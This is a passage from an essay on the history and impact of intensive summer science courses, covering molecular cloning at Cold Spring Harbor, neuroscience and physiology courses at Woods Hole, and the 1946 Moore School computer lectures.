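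Nancy Hopkins helped teach the tumor-virus course in 1979. She argued for replacing it with a cloning course and insisted that Tom Maniatis, whose laboratory was leading the development of cloning methods, should teach it. Maniatis remembers Watson asking him to teach it. He brought his postdoc Ed Fritsch, who assembled the supplies and adapted the protocols, and Hopkins became the third instructor. The night before the first class, frayed wires in a piece of equipment started a fire that filled the teaching laboratory with smoke, and the staff stayed late to clean up.

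Over three weeks the students heard 21 lectures, at nine in the morning or eight in the evening, and spent the days in the lab. They first learned to build a library, a collection of phages that together contain nearly all the DNA of an organism. To make one, the experimenter cuts the DNA with enzymes and inserts the fragments into a phage called lambda. When the phages are spread over a dish of bacteria, each one makes a plaque that contains many copies of its fragment. The students then screened the plaques for one gene. They transferred some DNA from each plaque to a filter and added a radioactive strand that would stick only to the matching sequence, so that a dark spot on photographic film showed which plaque to pick. They also learned to make DNA for cloning from messenger RNA, the copy of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein.

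A short calculation shows why they needed to screen so many plaques at once. A mammal has roughly three billion base pairs of DNA, and a lambda phage can carry about 20,000 extra ones, so 150,000 fragments add up to one genome. But fragments enter the library at random, and some appear several times while others are missing. If a library contains *m* genomes' worth of fragments, the Poisson distribution that phage students used for infections puts the chance of missing a given fragment at

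P(0) = e⁻ᵐ

With one genome's worth, the chance is 37%. Reducing it to 1% requires *m* = 4.6, or about 690,000 plaques.

Helen Donis-Keller, a course assistant, recalled that getting the experiments to work was a lot of trouble, even with expert instructors in the room.

Some students arrived with a project of their own. The Dutch scientist Gert-Jan van Ommen failed to get a place in 1980, but applied again and took the course in 1981. He brought DNA from a goat with an inherited thyroid disease, hoping to clone the gene for a thyroid protein, and he eventually succeeded. Back in the Netherlands, he wrote a long report on the techniques he had learned and sent it to the country's other molecular biologists. He was already more advanced than many of his classmates, so the course was not the only reason for his success.

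### The manual

Watson had been planning for years to publish the contents of the courses. In 1970 the laboratory was preparing two course manuals, one on a well-studied group of bacterial genes and one on animal cell culture. He reasoned that most students in the courses taught at universities or soon would, and that printed instructions would help them introduce the material there. If this worked, universities would eventually take over teaching the material, and Cold Spring Harbor would have to find something newer to teach.

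The cloning course was an obvious candidate for a manual. Maniatis had recently moved to the California Institute of Technology and agreed to write one only if he had significant help. Watson persuaded Joe Sambrook, a tumor virologist at the laboratory who never formally taught the course, to join Maniatis and Fritsch. The three published *Molecular Cloning: A Laboratory Manual* in 1982. Hopkins was not an author and later told Creager that she felt she should have been invited. Maniatis and Fritsch were puzzled that she had not raised it at the time.

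The book's 545 pages roughly followed the order in which a scientist would clone a gene. It explained the biology behind the procedures well enough for readers to work out what had gone wrong when one failed, and its drawings showed them where to put their hands when pouring a gel. It also advised them on how to spend less on enzymes, their most expensive supplies. A plastic ring binding let it lie flat on the bench. The chapter on plasmids, small rings of DNA used to carry genes into bacteria, repeated and expanded material from the 1980 course.

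The laboratory had more than 5,000 orders for the manual before publication. In 1983 it sold 37,337 copies of the manual and 24,234 copies of all its other titles combined. In 1980 its total sales of books, abstracts and manuals had been 16,041. The manual sold over 200,000 copies across its editions, and many biologists called it the "bible".

Creager argues that the manual helped genetic engineering spread rapidly through the life sciences and industry. The sales figures support this, as does the laboratory's observation that many university courses quickly adopted the book. But she points out that looser regulation and a rush of venture capital into biotechnology also encouraged people to take up cloning in those years, and nobody has separated the effects. Her account of how scientists used the book relies partly on interviews with its authors and users, which she checked against documents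 where she could.

The cloning course continued after the manual was published. Fritsch taught it again in the summer of 1982, just as the book went on sale. The laboratory still offered it in the summer of 1989, along with an advanced version and courses on yeast genetics and mouse embryos, according to the abstract of a 1989 award for Cold Spring Harbor students in Grantome, a database of research grants. The advanced version suggests that some applicants already knew the basic methods and wanted further training.

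It is harder to tell whether demand fell. Applications could have dropped by more than 80% from the 172 received in 1980 and still been twice the 16 places available. The 1989 award also paid for students who could not otherwise have come. If demand did fall, university courses based on the manual could have drawn students away, as university courses did with tumor viruses, even if few people learned at home from the book. Some researchers also complained that the manual was out of date as soon as it appeared. A second edition planned for 1984 came out only in 1989, when scientists could already copy DNA in a test tube using a new technique, the polymerase chain reaction.

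### Synthetic biology and its ten-year review

In 2013 the laboratory added a course on synthetic biology, in which scientists design and build DNA to make cells do something new. *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course at Cold Spring Harbor* (Haynes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a social gathering on the last day of a 2011 symposium in Suzhou, China. The founders had a harder task than Fink and Sherman because synthetic biology was changing fast and had no settled techniques to teach.

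In the first week of the two-week course, 16 students in three sections rotate through four one-day classes on basic techniques. In the second, they choose two three-day research projects that the instructors bring from their own laboratories, so this week resembles a very short research residency. The organizers can also replace one class or project when a method becomes outdated, instead of closing the whole course, as Watson did. They added CRISPR, a tool for cutting and editing DNA at a chosen place, in the second year and computer modeling in the third.

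One exercise, the Five Primer Challenge, gives students a plasmid that makes bacteria glow a moderately bright green. They may design up to five short pieces of DNA and have three or four days to produce the brightest bacteria they can. Another part of the course uses extracts that express genes outside living cells and give results in hours instead of days. Students therefore have time to try another idea before the course ends if the first fails.

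In their review, Haynes and colleagues counted 143 alumni from 2013 to 2023, with no classes in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. Doctoral students made up 58% of them. Only 19% had a technical background in synthetic biology, and others came from chemistry, physics, mathematics and art. The team looked up alumni's later jobs on LinkedIn and institutional websites. Most had stayed in or moved to positions related to synthetic biology, including 43 who took jobs in industrial biotechnology and 16 who became academic faculty.

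These results describe alumni's careers but do not measure how many people changed fields. The review reports students' backgrounds and later jobs separately, so readers cannot tell how many of the physicists or chemists stayed in synthetic biology. Its job categories are broad, and the 43 industry positions include consulting and sales. Haynes and colleagues treat 17 moves from doctoral student to postdoc as a sign that the course makes applicants more competitive, although this is the normal next step after a doctorate. They had no comparison group, such as rejected applicants, and they deliberately chose people whose careers were already well under way. They acknowledge that alumni may have stayed in the field because they were interested in it before the course. Relying on online profiles also favors people who keep them up to date, and the review omits the number of alumni whose careers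 the team could not trace.

The course's effect on research is easier to trace than its effect on careers, because it doesn't require guessing what career a student would otherwise have had. In 2013 students and instructors measured for the first time how fast certain gene networks made only of RNA respond, which led to a publication. A topic from the 2015 course led one student to develop a cell-free test for contaminants in water. Instructors' laboratories supplied the projects and much of the expertise, so these results are partly their achievement.

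## The laboratory courses at Woods Hole

Research projects take up most of the summer at the Marine Biological Laboratory (MBL) in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, compared with the second week of the synthetic biology course at Cold Spring Harbor. MBL has combined teaching and research since it opened in 1888, and many of its students later returned, according to *Woods Hole Marine Biological Laboratory* (2018). Its founding director, Charles Otis Whitman, argued in his first annual report that active researchers make the best instructors. *The Global Challenge in Neuroscience Education and Training* (Nishi, Castañeda and colleagues, 2016) quotes him in making a case for the courses. MBL's head of education and seven people who had directed the courses wrote the paper.

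Marine animals made difficult experiments possible. A squid has a nerve fiber up to a millimeter wide, which is wide enough for an experimenter to slide an electrode inside. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used such fibers, and a technique that Kenneth Cole had developed, to measure how ions (charged atoms) flow across the membrane of a nerve cell. They won a Nobel Prize in 1963 for this work, which the encyclopedia article *Marine Biological Laboratory* calls the basis of the modern understanding of nerve signals. Marine animals also suited beginners, because their tissue can keep working for hours in a dish of seawater and a student who damaged one preparation could start again with another animal from the tanks.

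MBL's first laboratory course, in zoology, began in the year it opened. In 1978 it became Neural Systems and Behavior, a course on how networks of nerve cells produce behavior, under Alan Gelperin of Princeton University. The Grass Foundation provided start-up money and lent equipment, and students worked around the old saltwater tanks, according to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Course History*. A second course, Neurobiology, focuses on the cells and their molecules. It probably began around 1970, given that Rae Nishi took it in 1977 and a much later NIH grant abstract records 37 consecutive summers. James Bower and Christof Koch of Caltech founded a third course, Methods in Computational Neuroscience, in 1988.

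### A day and a rotation in Neurobiology

The Neurobiology course at the Marine Biological Laboratory (MBL) lasted eight weeks in 2016 and six in 2026. According to the *Neurobiology Course Syllabus 2026* (2026), the lecture on a typical day runs from 9 to 11 a.m. and cannot start until every student is there. Students work in the lab from 1:30 to 6 p.m., have dinner, and usually return to the lab until midnight. On Mondays a visiting scientist lectures in the evening instead, and Sundays are free. Other MBL courses keep similar hours. *The Day of a 2017 Embryology Student* (2017), a blog post by a student called radikes, describes most days as lasting until two or three in the morning. After each lecture, the class questioned the speaker in a room they called the "Sweat Box".

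The first half of the 2026 Neurobiology course, from June 2 to June 19, covers the electrical activity of nerve cells. On the second day, students hear a lecture on a technique called voltage clamp, then spend the afternoon and evening taking short turns at each rig. A rig is a microscope connected to amplifiers and to devices that move an electrode by tiny amounts. The turns continue the next afternoon, and that evening students form project groups in an event listed as the "Jar of Destiny", presumably a draw.

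To record from a cell, a student presses the tip of a fine glass pipette against it and applies gentle suction, so that the membrane seals to the glass. A little more suction breaks the membrane under the tip and connects the pipette to the inside of the cell. The amplifier can then hold the cell at a chosen voltage. The current it has to supply depends on how many ion channels, the pores through which ions cross the membrane, are open:

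*I* = *g* × (*V* − *E*)

Here *I* is the current and *V* is the voltage. *E* is the voltage at which no current would flow through those channels, and *g* is their conductance, which rises as more of them open.

Many attempts fail because the pipette seals poorly against the cell, so current leaks around the tip and mixes with the current from the cell. When the inside of the cell is 70 millivolts below its surroundings, a seal with a resistance of 10 billion ohms leaks 7 picoamperes (trillionths of an ampere), but one of 100 million ohms leaks 700 picoamperes. A single channel typically passes only a few. A student with a leaky seal has to throw away the pipette, find another healthy cell and try again.

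In 2018, students had just under two weeks to learn six different rigs. Ellen Lumpkin, who helped direct the course that year, told the Marine Biological Laboratory that the goal was for every student to make a successful recording by the end of each day. The 2026 schedule allows about nine hours of lab work on a full day, so one successful recording is a modest goal, which suggests that the instructors expect students to fail often.

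In 2026 the groups have eleven working days for their projects. They present early data twice, each time over a pizza lunch. They spend June 18 on analysis, present their results the next afternoon, and then have a party and two days off. The second half of the course repeats the pattern with microscopes: two days of rotations, another "Jar of Destiny", new projects and final presentations. The students also build a float for the town's Fourth of July parade and clean the lab on the last day.

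Nishi and colleagues stress that students in the Neurobiology course never follow written laboratory exercises and that every experiment is new. The phage course of 1945, by contrast, had a set program. Neurobiology instructors can't know what an experiment should show, but they can tell whether the seal is tight and the cell healthy, so a beginner gets immediate feedback on technique while working on an open question.

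Neural Systems and Behavior gives beginners a simpler start. Every student first works on the leech, which John Nicholls had used for his course at Cold Spring Harbor. They put electrodes inside its nerve cells, inject dye to see the cells' shapes, and learn to identify each cell from its electrical activity, according to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Course Structure and Modules*. Nishi and colleagues report that students recorded from inside a cell on their first evening. Toward the end of the leech cycle, students work in pairs on a small research project. Students then choose among other animals, such as electric fish, mice, zebrafish and fruit flies, and in several of these modules they spend one week learning methods and another on their own project. Ron Hoy, who succeeded Gelperin, introduced this choice of animals.

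The NIH grant abstract *Neural Systems and Behavior* (2020) describes students as having "mastered complex techniques" by the end of each two-week cycle. "Mastered" is probably too strong, since the abstract was written to win funding. Still, some of the work has been good enough to publish. Nishi and colleagues cite two papers, from 2013 and 2016, that include data from MBL courses.

### What physicists learned in the computational course

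In the Methods in Computational Neuroscience course, students simulated nerve cells in software. Marine Biological Laboratory's *Methods In Computational Neuroscience Course* (1989) reports that 52 people applied that year for 20 places. The students attended about 60 lectures of up to two hours each over four weeks, and had 25 workstations lent by a computer manufacturer. The directors chose applicants who already knew both computer science and neuroscience, because such students could follow advanced discussions immediately, and this put physicists who knew nothing about the brain at a disadvantage.

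*Training in Methods in Computational Neuroscience* (Bower and Koch, 1992) lists 23 students. One was a physicist, one a mathematician, and three were electrical engineers. Another came from biomedical engineering and two from biophysics. Most of the others already worked on the brain or in another part of biology or medicine. As in the early phage course, people from the physical sciences were a minority.

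The early lectures covered material that a physicist could pick up quickly. Hodgkin and Huxley had described a patch of nerve membrane as an electrical circuit, in which the membrane stores charge and the ion channels act as resistors that change with the voltage:

*C* × d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*₁*m*³*h*(*V* − *E*₁) − *g*₂*n*⁴(*V* − *E*₂) − *g*₃(*V* − *E*₃)

*C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is the current that the experimenter injects. The other three terms are the currents carried by sodium, potassium and a steady leak, each of the same form as the voltage-clamp equation. The variables *m*, *h* and *n* lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation that depends on the voltage. A single nerve impulse begins when the voltage rises far enough that *m* increases quickly and sodium rushes in, which raises the voltage further.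 Then *h* falls, which shuts off the sodium current, and *n* rises, which lets potassium out and brings the voltage back down.

A real nerve cell has long branches, and its voltage differs from place to place. The students therefore divided the cell into short compartments, wrote the equation for each one, and added the current flowing in from each neighboring compartment. That current is the difference in voltage between the two compartments divided by the resistance between them. The students learned numerical methods for solving thousands of these equations together. Later lectures covered information theory, the visual system and the small circuits that produce rhythmic movements such as swimming. In the final week of the 1992 course, Rodney Douglas gave a tutorial on modeling neurons in silicon, a subject close to that of the later workshop in Telluride, Colorado.

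According to GENESIS, most students built their models in the Caltech simulator of the same name, which the course used from 1988 to 1997. In 1989, Tony Bell and Paul Bush modeled a Purkinje cell, a large and heavily branched cell from the cerebellum, with 1,089 compartments and more than 3,000 sets of channels. In the model, an impulse that started in the cell body spread through all the branches within one or two milliseconds, as it might in a living cell. Their workstation took 40 seconds to simulate one millisecond, so a full second would have taken about eleven hours.

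The physicist in the 1992 class was Brandt Kehoe, a professor at California State University, Fresno. He wanted to explain the irregular gaps between a nerve cell's impulses. An existing theory gave the probability of a gap of length *t* as

*P*(*t*) = *N* × *t*^(−3/2) × e^(−*a*/*t* − *bt*)

where *a* depends on how easily the cell fires, *b* on how fast its inputs arrive, and *N* makes the probabilities add up to one. Kehoe built a model cell, sent it random inputs, and compared its gaps with the formula. They matched well except at the highest input rate. But he had expected *a* to stay constant when the input rate changed, and it didn't. He ran out of time before he could vary the cell's properties to find out why. By then he was already exploring a network model with the neuroscientist David Zipser, so the course did not introduce him to the field, but it did give him a working program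 and a question to take home.

Other students accomplished less. One of the electrical engineers, from Australia, wrote that she had arrived with unrealistic expectations and had produced "nothing useful", only small changes to an existing tutorial. She didn't know enough about particular nervous systems to decide what to simulate. Another engineer, who was used to writing his own code, struggled mainly because GENESIS made the underlying equations hard to see. Bower and Koch printed these reports largely unedited, which makes them more useful than most of what short courses publish about themselves.

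The directors also recorded complaints from several students in 1989 that lecturers spent too much time on their own results and too little on methods and on earlier models that had failed. By 1992 the directors had settled on a core group of lecturers who concentrated on general issues. They also offered an optional fifth week for finishing projects, but only one student took it. A later version of the course reserved its whole fourth week for projects, according to NIH (2008).

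Several students from the computational course went on to lead the field. The class of 1997 included Mark Goldman, who became a director of the course in 2013, and Karl Deisseroth and Mark Schnitzer, both later at Stanford. The Fairhall Lab, run by a former director of the course, has posted a picture of the class. Students who could win a place in the course might have done well without it.

### Physiology before and after its redesign

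The Physiology course is older than any of these neuroscience programs under its present name. The biologist Jacques Loeb founded it in the 1890s, and it traditionally brought together instructors from different sciences. James Spudich, a biochemist known for his work on how muscle proteins produce movement, was there in the summers of 1962 and 1963. He had studied chemistry at the University of Illinois, where he worked with the course's director, Woody Hastings.

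In *One must reconstitute the functions of interest from purified proteins*, Spudich (2024) recalls a range of subjects that few university departments then offered together. Ken van Holde taught the physical properties of proteins, with lab work on their weight and shape. Two microbial geneticists had students isolate mutant bacteria, find out which nutrients the mutants needed, and transfer genes between bacteria. Shinya Inoué brought the microscopes he was developing to watch cells divide, and Andrew Szent-Györgyi introduced Spudich to muscle research. The guest lecturers in 1963 included Herman Kalckar, one of the six students in the first phage course.

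Spudich credits the course with two later decisions. After finishing his doctorate in biochemistry at Stanford, he spent three years on two postdocs, one in genetics and one in structural biology, and chose a muscle laboratory for the second. The usual next step was one year in Europe on a similar problem, and his doctoral supervisor, Arthur Kornberg, told him he would be an old man before he did creative research of his own. In 1971, as a new assistant professor with a grant to study bacterial spores, Spudich sent the funding agency a one-page explanation and used the grant to study muscle proteins instead.

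This is a successful scientist's memory of events some sixty years earlier, and he was not a typical student. He had already published three papers with Hastings, and he appears on the 1963 list as an assistant instructor. But the link to muscle is specific and believable. His doctoral department focused so heavily on purifying proteins that it had no microscope when he arrived, so he probably did not become interested in other methods there.

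In 2004 the directors decided to mix the sciences among the students as well. The course had long admitted some physicists, engineers and mathematicians, but now about half of the roughly 28 students would come from cell biology and half from the physical and computational sciences. Vale, DeRisi and colleagues (2012), who taught this version, describe it in *Interdisciplinary Graduate Training in Teaching Labs*. The course ran for seven weeks, six days a week and about fourteen hours a day, for a total of nearly 600 hours.

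The course began with a six-day "boot camp" in which everyone spent two days each on biochemistry, microscopy and programming. Computer scientists dissected the optic lobes of squid and purified proteins. Biologists wrote simple code to find structures inside cells in microscope images. Vale and colleagues admit that two days is too short to make anyone an expert, but they wanted students to see what an unfamiliar method could do and be willing to try it later.

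The remaining six weeks consisted of three research projects, each with eleven days of experiments and analysis and one day of presentations. Instructors brought ideas that they usually had not tested in their own laboratories, and two to four students with mixed backgrounds worked on each project. To save time, the staff prepared many of the materials, such as cell lines, in advance. Students could take a project in a new direction or propose their own. The physicists, many of whom were used to observation and modeling, had to learn to set up controlled experiments.

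Vale and colleagues think fear of looking ignorant keeps students and senior scientists out of new fields. So the instructors also tried unfamiliar methods, and students watched them struggle with a program or a microscope. Seeing this may matter more to a scientist changing fields than to a beginner, because someone with a doctorate and a reputation has more to lose by asking an elementary question.

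Between 2005 and 2012, 23 research papers and 59 meeting abstracts cited the course in their acknowledgments or author affiliations. Of 176 students polled, 78 (44%) said they had kept working on an experiment or question they first encountered there, a high proportion for projects that lasted less than two weeks. But the figure combines biologists with physicists and does not count field switches. Vale and colleagues had no comparison group, and they describe a rigorous evaluation of long-term careers as a future goal.

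MBL's larger alumni survey, completed in 2016, asked mainly for opinions. Nishi and colleagues report 612 replies, a response rate of 56%. Of the respondents, 99% rated their course as transformative or highly worthwhile, and 95% agreed that it had helped build their confidence in learning new techniques. People who enjoyed a course are more likely to answer a survey about it, but even if everyone who did not reply had been disappointed, more than half of those contacted would still have given the top ratings. The reported survey figures do not show how many alumni switched fields. Nishi and colleagues write that postdocs and assistant professors from physics, pure mathematics, computer science and engineering use the neuroscience courses every year to move into experimental work, but do not say how many.

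### What the courses cost and who can attend

Around 2024, one course at the Marine Biological Laboratory charged $13,293, made up of $7,650 for tuition and $5,643 for room and board, according to the laboratory's *Financial and Course Support*. In 1993, the computational course charged $1,500 for four weeks, including room and board, or about $3,300 in 2024 prices.

Grants pay for much of the rest. NIH's *Neural Systems and Behavior* (2024) records an award of $208,540 for that year, or about $10,400 per student if the course had its usual 20. Adding this to the fees would not give a reliable full cost per student, because some grant money may go toward financial aid. The full cost also includes equipment and the instructors' time, both of which a university would have to provide if it wanted to copy the course.

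Manufacturers lend most of the advanced equipment. In the summer of 2016 they lent MBL's courses and researchers $23 million worth, according to Nishi and colleagues, who doubt that any single university could match it. The loans give students access to the newest instruments, and the manufacturers presumably hope that some students will later buy one. But the courses also depend on the manufacturers' decisions. Sun Microsystems supplied hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of workstations for the computational course in 1992, but the next year's directors expected to have to rent theirs.

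The courses need almost as many teachers as students, and sometimes more. *Enhancing graduate and post-doctoral training* reports that more than 30 faculty members teach the 20 students in Neural Systems and Behavior. The 1992 computational course listed two directors, 14 lecturers, five teaching assistants and two computer managers for its 23 students, though most lecturers stayed only a few days. Nishi and colleagues call the teaching a "labor of love", though the article discloses that MBL pays its course directors. They say that scientists come partly because Woods Hole has no committees or administrative work to interrupt them. Instructors may also find a new collaborator or get the first results from an untested idea, which helps explain why they give up part of their summer.

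MBL tries to make its courses accessible, though a course with 20 places, a high price and famous teachers can easily seem exclusive. It considers applications without looking at the applicant's finances. At the course that charged $13,293, everyone who asked for aid in 2024 received some, but aid at MBL typically covers 50% to 100% of a student's need, so some students still have to find thousands of dollars. Nishi and colleagues report that in 2016, 57% of students in MBL's research courses were women and 58% were foreign nationals. Among US students, 34% belonged to underrepresented minority groups. MBL also runs a separate program, SPINES, that introduces neuroscientists from such groups to mentors and professional contacts. About 400 people had taken it by 2016, and some returned for the longer laboratory courses.

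These figures are evidence against the charge that the courses admit only a narrow kind of person, but the classes are still small. Nishi and colleagues argue that 20 students and their instructors can carry the methods back to as many as 40 institutions. Vale and colleagues suggest that universities run similar courses themselves. At the University of California, San Francisco, new doctoral students from physics, engineering, computer science and biology start with a week-long boot camp and then work in teams on real research problems. In one exercise they build a microscope from basic lenses and parts and use it to study single cells. Where a university has no teaching laboratory, professors can open their own laboratories for two weeks, as two of the San Francisco instructors have done. Vale and colleagues see the academic calendar as an obstacle, because students who take several courses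 at once cannot spend whole days in one laboratory.

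## The Moore School Lectures of 1946

In the summer of 1946, the Moore School of Electrical Engineering at the University of Pennsylvania in Philadelphia held a course on building a kind of computer that did not exist yet. The instructors at Cold Spring Harbor and Woods Hole, by contrast, taught methods they already used in their own laboratories.

### ENIAC and the stored program

On February 14, 1946, the school had shown the public ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. The school's engineers had worked on it in secret since 1943 for the US Army, which needed ballistic tables for its guns. According to Redmond's *Project Whirlwind* (1975), ENIAC contained 18,000 vacuum tubes and could multiply two ten-digit numbers in under three thousandths of a second, about a thousand times faster than Harvard's electromechanical Mark I.

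Changing from one problem to another was much slower. Operators programmed ENIAC by setting switches and plugging in cables, and, as NIST's *Computer Development at the National Bureau of Standards* explains, the machine could not change those instructions as fast as it calculated. Its fast memory also held only twenty numbers. The engineers knew about ENIAC's shortcomings before they finished it, but they froze the design because the Army wanted a usable machine quickly, according to the University of Manchester's *The 1946 Moore School Lectures and a Digest of the Final Lectures*.

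They planned a successor, EDVAC, with room for about a thousand numbers. It would be a stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions as numbers in the same memory as its data. Suppose a programmer wants the sum of a hundred numbers in memory locations 200 to 299. One instruction makes the machine add the number in location 200 to a running total. The next few add one to the address inside that first instruction, so that it refers to location 201, and send the machine back to carry it out again. After a hundred rounds, a test ends the loop. The program therefore needs only a handful of instructions instead of a hundred. To run a different problem, an operator loads new numbers without rewiring the machine.

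All this required a large, fast memory. J. Presper Eckert, one of ENIAC's two main designers, proposed storing digits as sound. A crystal at one end of a tube of mercury turns electrical pulses into sound, which travels fairly slowly to a second crystal at the other end. The second crystal turns the sound back into electrical pulses, and a circuit cleans them up and sends them around again. The digits keep circulating until the machine needs them.

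The mathematician John von Neumann joined the project in 1944 and wrote up the plan in the spring of 1945 as the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. Historians still disagree about how many of the ideas were his and how many came from Eckert and ENIAC's other main designer, John Mauchly. The draft was "enormously influential" and many people read it in typescript, according to *To the First Generation*, a chapter on the history of early computers. But von Neumann had deliberately left out most of the engineering, and few people outside Philadelphia had built electronic circuits on a similar scale.

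### What the students heard

The school expected many requests for visits, so its dean, Harold Pender, proposed a single course for invited guests. The staff had less than two months to plan it. By then the ENIAC team had broken up. Eckert and Mauchly had left in March after a dispute over patents and started their own computer company. Von Neumann was designing another machine at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, with Herman Goldstine and Arthur Burks from the old team. The school hired them all back as lecturers, paying Eckert and Mauchly $1,200 each and Goldstine $50 a lecture.

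The course began on July 8 and lasted eight weeks. The 28 students were experienced engineers and mathematicians from 20 organizations. Twelve came from the US armed forces and their laboratories, and six from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Bell Telephone Laboratories sent Claude Shannon, who later founded information theory. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge and a mathematician from Manchester were to come from England. Accounts differ on whether the mathematician was David Rees or I. J. Good.

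The course usually had one or two lectures in the morning, followed by informal seminars and discussion in the afternoon. It was a lecture school, like those that physicists later set up in Europe. The program of 48 lectures survives in the University of Manchester's *Moore School Computer Course 1946*. Early lectures covered the history and uses of calculating machines. Others covered circuits for adding and multiplying, magnetic recording, printers, and conversion between decimal and binary numbers. Goldstine and Burks gave eight lectures on numerical methods, which reduce problems such as differential equations to ordinary arithmetic.

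Two lectures were about how rounding errors build up, which matters a great deal in a machine that could do 10,000 multiplications in half a minute. If each rounding is off by at most half a unit in the last digit, the errors from 10,000 steps could in the worst case add up to 5,000 units. If they are random, most of them cancel out, and the typical total is only about

√(10,000 ÷ 12) ≈ 29 units.

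The last two weeks were mainly about whole machines. Lecturers presented five designs that no one had built. They also disagreed about what to use for memory. Eckert favored mercury, the Radio Corporation of America was developing a vacuum tube called the Selectron, and the Naval Ordnance Laboratory was investigating the cathode ray tubes used in radar and television.

The organizers had not intended to teach ENIAC, because they considered its design obsolete. But it was the only electronic digital computer the students could see in operation, and they petitioned to be taught about it. Mauchly and two colleagues added five lectures on it in mid-August.

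Neither the Moore School students nor their lecturers could run a stored-program instruction, whereas students on the phage course could plate a virus and find out the next day whether they had made a mistake. As late as May 1948, *The EDSAC*, an account of Wilkes's machine, still described ENIAC as the only electronic computing machine. The lectures covered "code and control", but nobody had yet discovered how hard it is to write a program without errors. When programmers at Cambridge began using a real machine, getting programs right was an unexpected problem and one of the most significant they faced, according to the University of Cambridge's *Celebrating EDSAC* (2026).

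### From Philadelphia to EDSAC

Wilkes is the clearest example of a student who went home and built a computer. He had studied long radio waves for his doctorate, worked on radar during the war, and became head of Cambridge's Mathematical Laboratory in September 1945. In May 1946, before he received his invitation to Philadelphia, a visitor lent him von Neumann's draft for one night. He "recognized this at once as the real thing", according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Maurice Vincent Wilkes*.

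Wilkes did not arrive until mid-August because ships were scarce so soon after the war. He had missed more than half of the course but decided that he had missed little of consequence, according to The Independent's *Maurice Wilkes*. He was in time for the ENIAC lectures and most of the complete designs, including one for a binary EDVAC that had a mercury memory and handled numbers one digit at a time. The machine he later built followed the same plan. He also got to know Eckert and Mauchly, and his colleague Douglas Hartree gave him introductions to Goldstine and computer builders at Harvard and MIT.

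Wilkes began designing his machine, EDSAC, on the *Queen Mary* on the way home, as Campbell-Kelly (2011) recounts in an obituary. He chose the name as a tribute to EDVAC. He needed no one's permission to build it at Cambridge, because developing computing machinery was already part of his job and the laboratory had money. In a talk printed in the Computer Conservation Society's *Resurrection* (1990), he recalled that he was the only person there who knew anything about building computers. When his engineer, Bill Renwick, joined in March 1947, Wilkes had to explain to him what a computer was.

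After the course, Wilkes still had to build a working memory for his machine. He based his first mercury tank on a design by Tommy Gold, who had worked on radar for the British Admiralty. He then had to make 32 tanks, all about five feet long and almost identical in length, with the crystals aligned to within a few minutes of arc. According to the Computer History Museum's *EDSAC*, each tank held 32 words of 18 binary digits, or 576 digits. Wilkes ran the machine at half a million pulses a second, half the rate other engineers were attempting, because the pulses were easier to keep apart. At that rate, the contents of a tank took just over a thousandth of a second to circulate once.

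EDSAC ran its first program on May 6, 1949, and was the first stored-program computer in regular use. EDVAC itself did not begin productive work until 1952. Wilkes held a meeting every two weeks that drew people from almost every computer project in Britain. In 1951 his laboratory, whose teachers by then had two years' experience of using a computer, held its own summer school in programming, which introduced a sizable share of the country's future computer professionals to the subject.

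It is less clear how much of this was due to the lectures. Wilkes already had the main idea and was convinced by it before he sailed. By August 1946, according to the University of Manchester's history, he had decided to build a computer, though he had no significant design. The lectures probably contributed engineering detail and contacts, and may have given him the confidence to start at once. Von Neumann's draft was already a year old, and the University of Manchester's *The 1946 Moore School Course* notes that the lecturers treated the EDVAC reports as "taken as read". The Cambridge booklet places von Neumann's presentation of the draft at the course, which makes the course look more decisive than it was.

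### The other early computers

Many accounts make a much larger claim. History of Information's *The Moore School Lectures Inspire the Construction of Early Stored-Program Computers* credits the course with spreading the EDVAC design to nearly all later computers. A list of computers that attendees built cannot establish this, for the same reason that a list of successful alumni cannot. It helps to know who led each project and whether work began before July 1946.

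| Machine | Did a student on the course lead it? | Had work begun before the course? |
|---|---|---|
| SEAC, National Bureau of Standards, Washington | Yes | No |
| SWAC, National Bureau of Standards, Los Angeles | No | No |
| Whirlwind, MIT | Not officially, though its leader attended some lectures | Yes |
| Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton | No, its leaders were lecturers | Yes |
| Manchester | No | Not on the machine itself |

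SEAC is the best case after EDSAC. Samuel Alexander, who led it, had taken the course, as had two members of his team, Robert Elbourn and Samuel Lubkin, who were then working for the Navy and the Army. NIST lists all three among the eleven people it gives special credit. The bureau had meant to buy its computers, and started SEAC only in 1948, when it became clear that the Univacs it was waiting for would be late. SEAC was in use by May 1950, according to Schooley. Its chief architect, Ralph Slutz, had not taken the course but had spent two years working on von Neumann's machine, as the obituary *Ralph J. Slutz* records. The team could therefore draw on more recent knowledge than the draft or the lectures, and it's hard to say which of these mattered most.

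Harry Huskey, who led SWAC, was not one of the 28 students. He had worked on ENIAC and then spent a year with Alan Turing's computer project in England, so he knew far more than the draft could have taught him. But the bureau sent three people to the lectures, and they may have made it more willing to pay for such a machine.

Whirlwind began as a flight simulator. Jay Forrester, the engineer in charge, was struggling to build it with analog equipment, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. In the autumn of 1945 a fellow engineer, Perry Crawford, told him about digital methods. By mid-November Forrester had visited the University of Pennsylvania and asked the Pentagon for the EDVAC reports. Two of his engineers enrolled in the course, where Crawford was one of the lecturers. Others from the laboratory took their places in some weeks, and Forrester attended some lectures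 himself. They presumably learned useful details, but reports and visits had set their direction eight months earlier.

The Princeton machine should not be on the list, because its designers came to Philadelphia to teach. Von Neumann had written the draft, and he, Burks and Goldstine finished a preliminary report on their new design in June 1946.

At Manchester, the mathematician Max Newman had a grant for a computer by August 1946, and one of his colleagues took the course. But the engineers Freddie Williams and Tom Kilburn built the machine, and neither attended, although Williams had visited the Moore School earlier that year. Williams had seen an experiment at Bell Laboratories that stored radar signals on a cathode ray tube, and by December 1946 he could store a single digit that way. Kilburn recalled in the Computer Conservation Society's bulletin that the only way he saw to find out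 whether the tube would work in a computer was to build one. He designed the smallest computer he could, and in June 1948 it became the first stored-program computer to run. Its memory came from radar research, although the general idea of such a machine could have come from the draft through Newman.

### Was the draft report enough?

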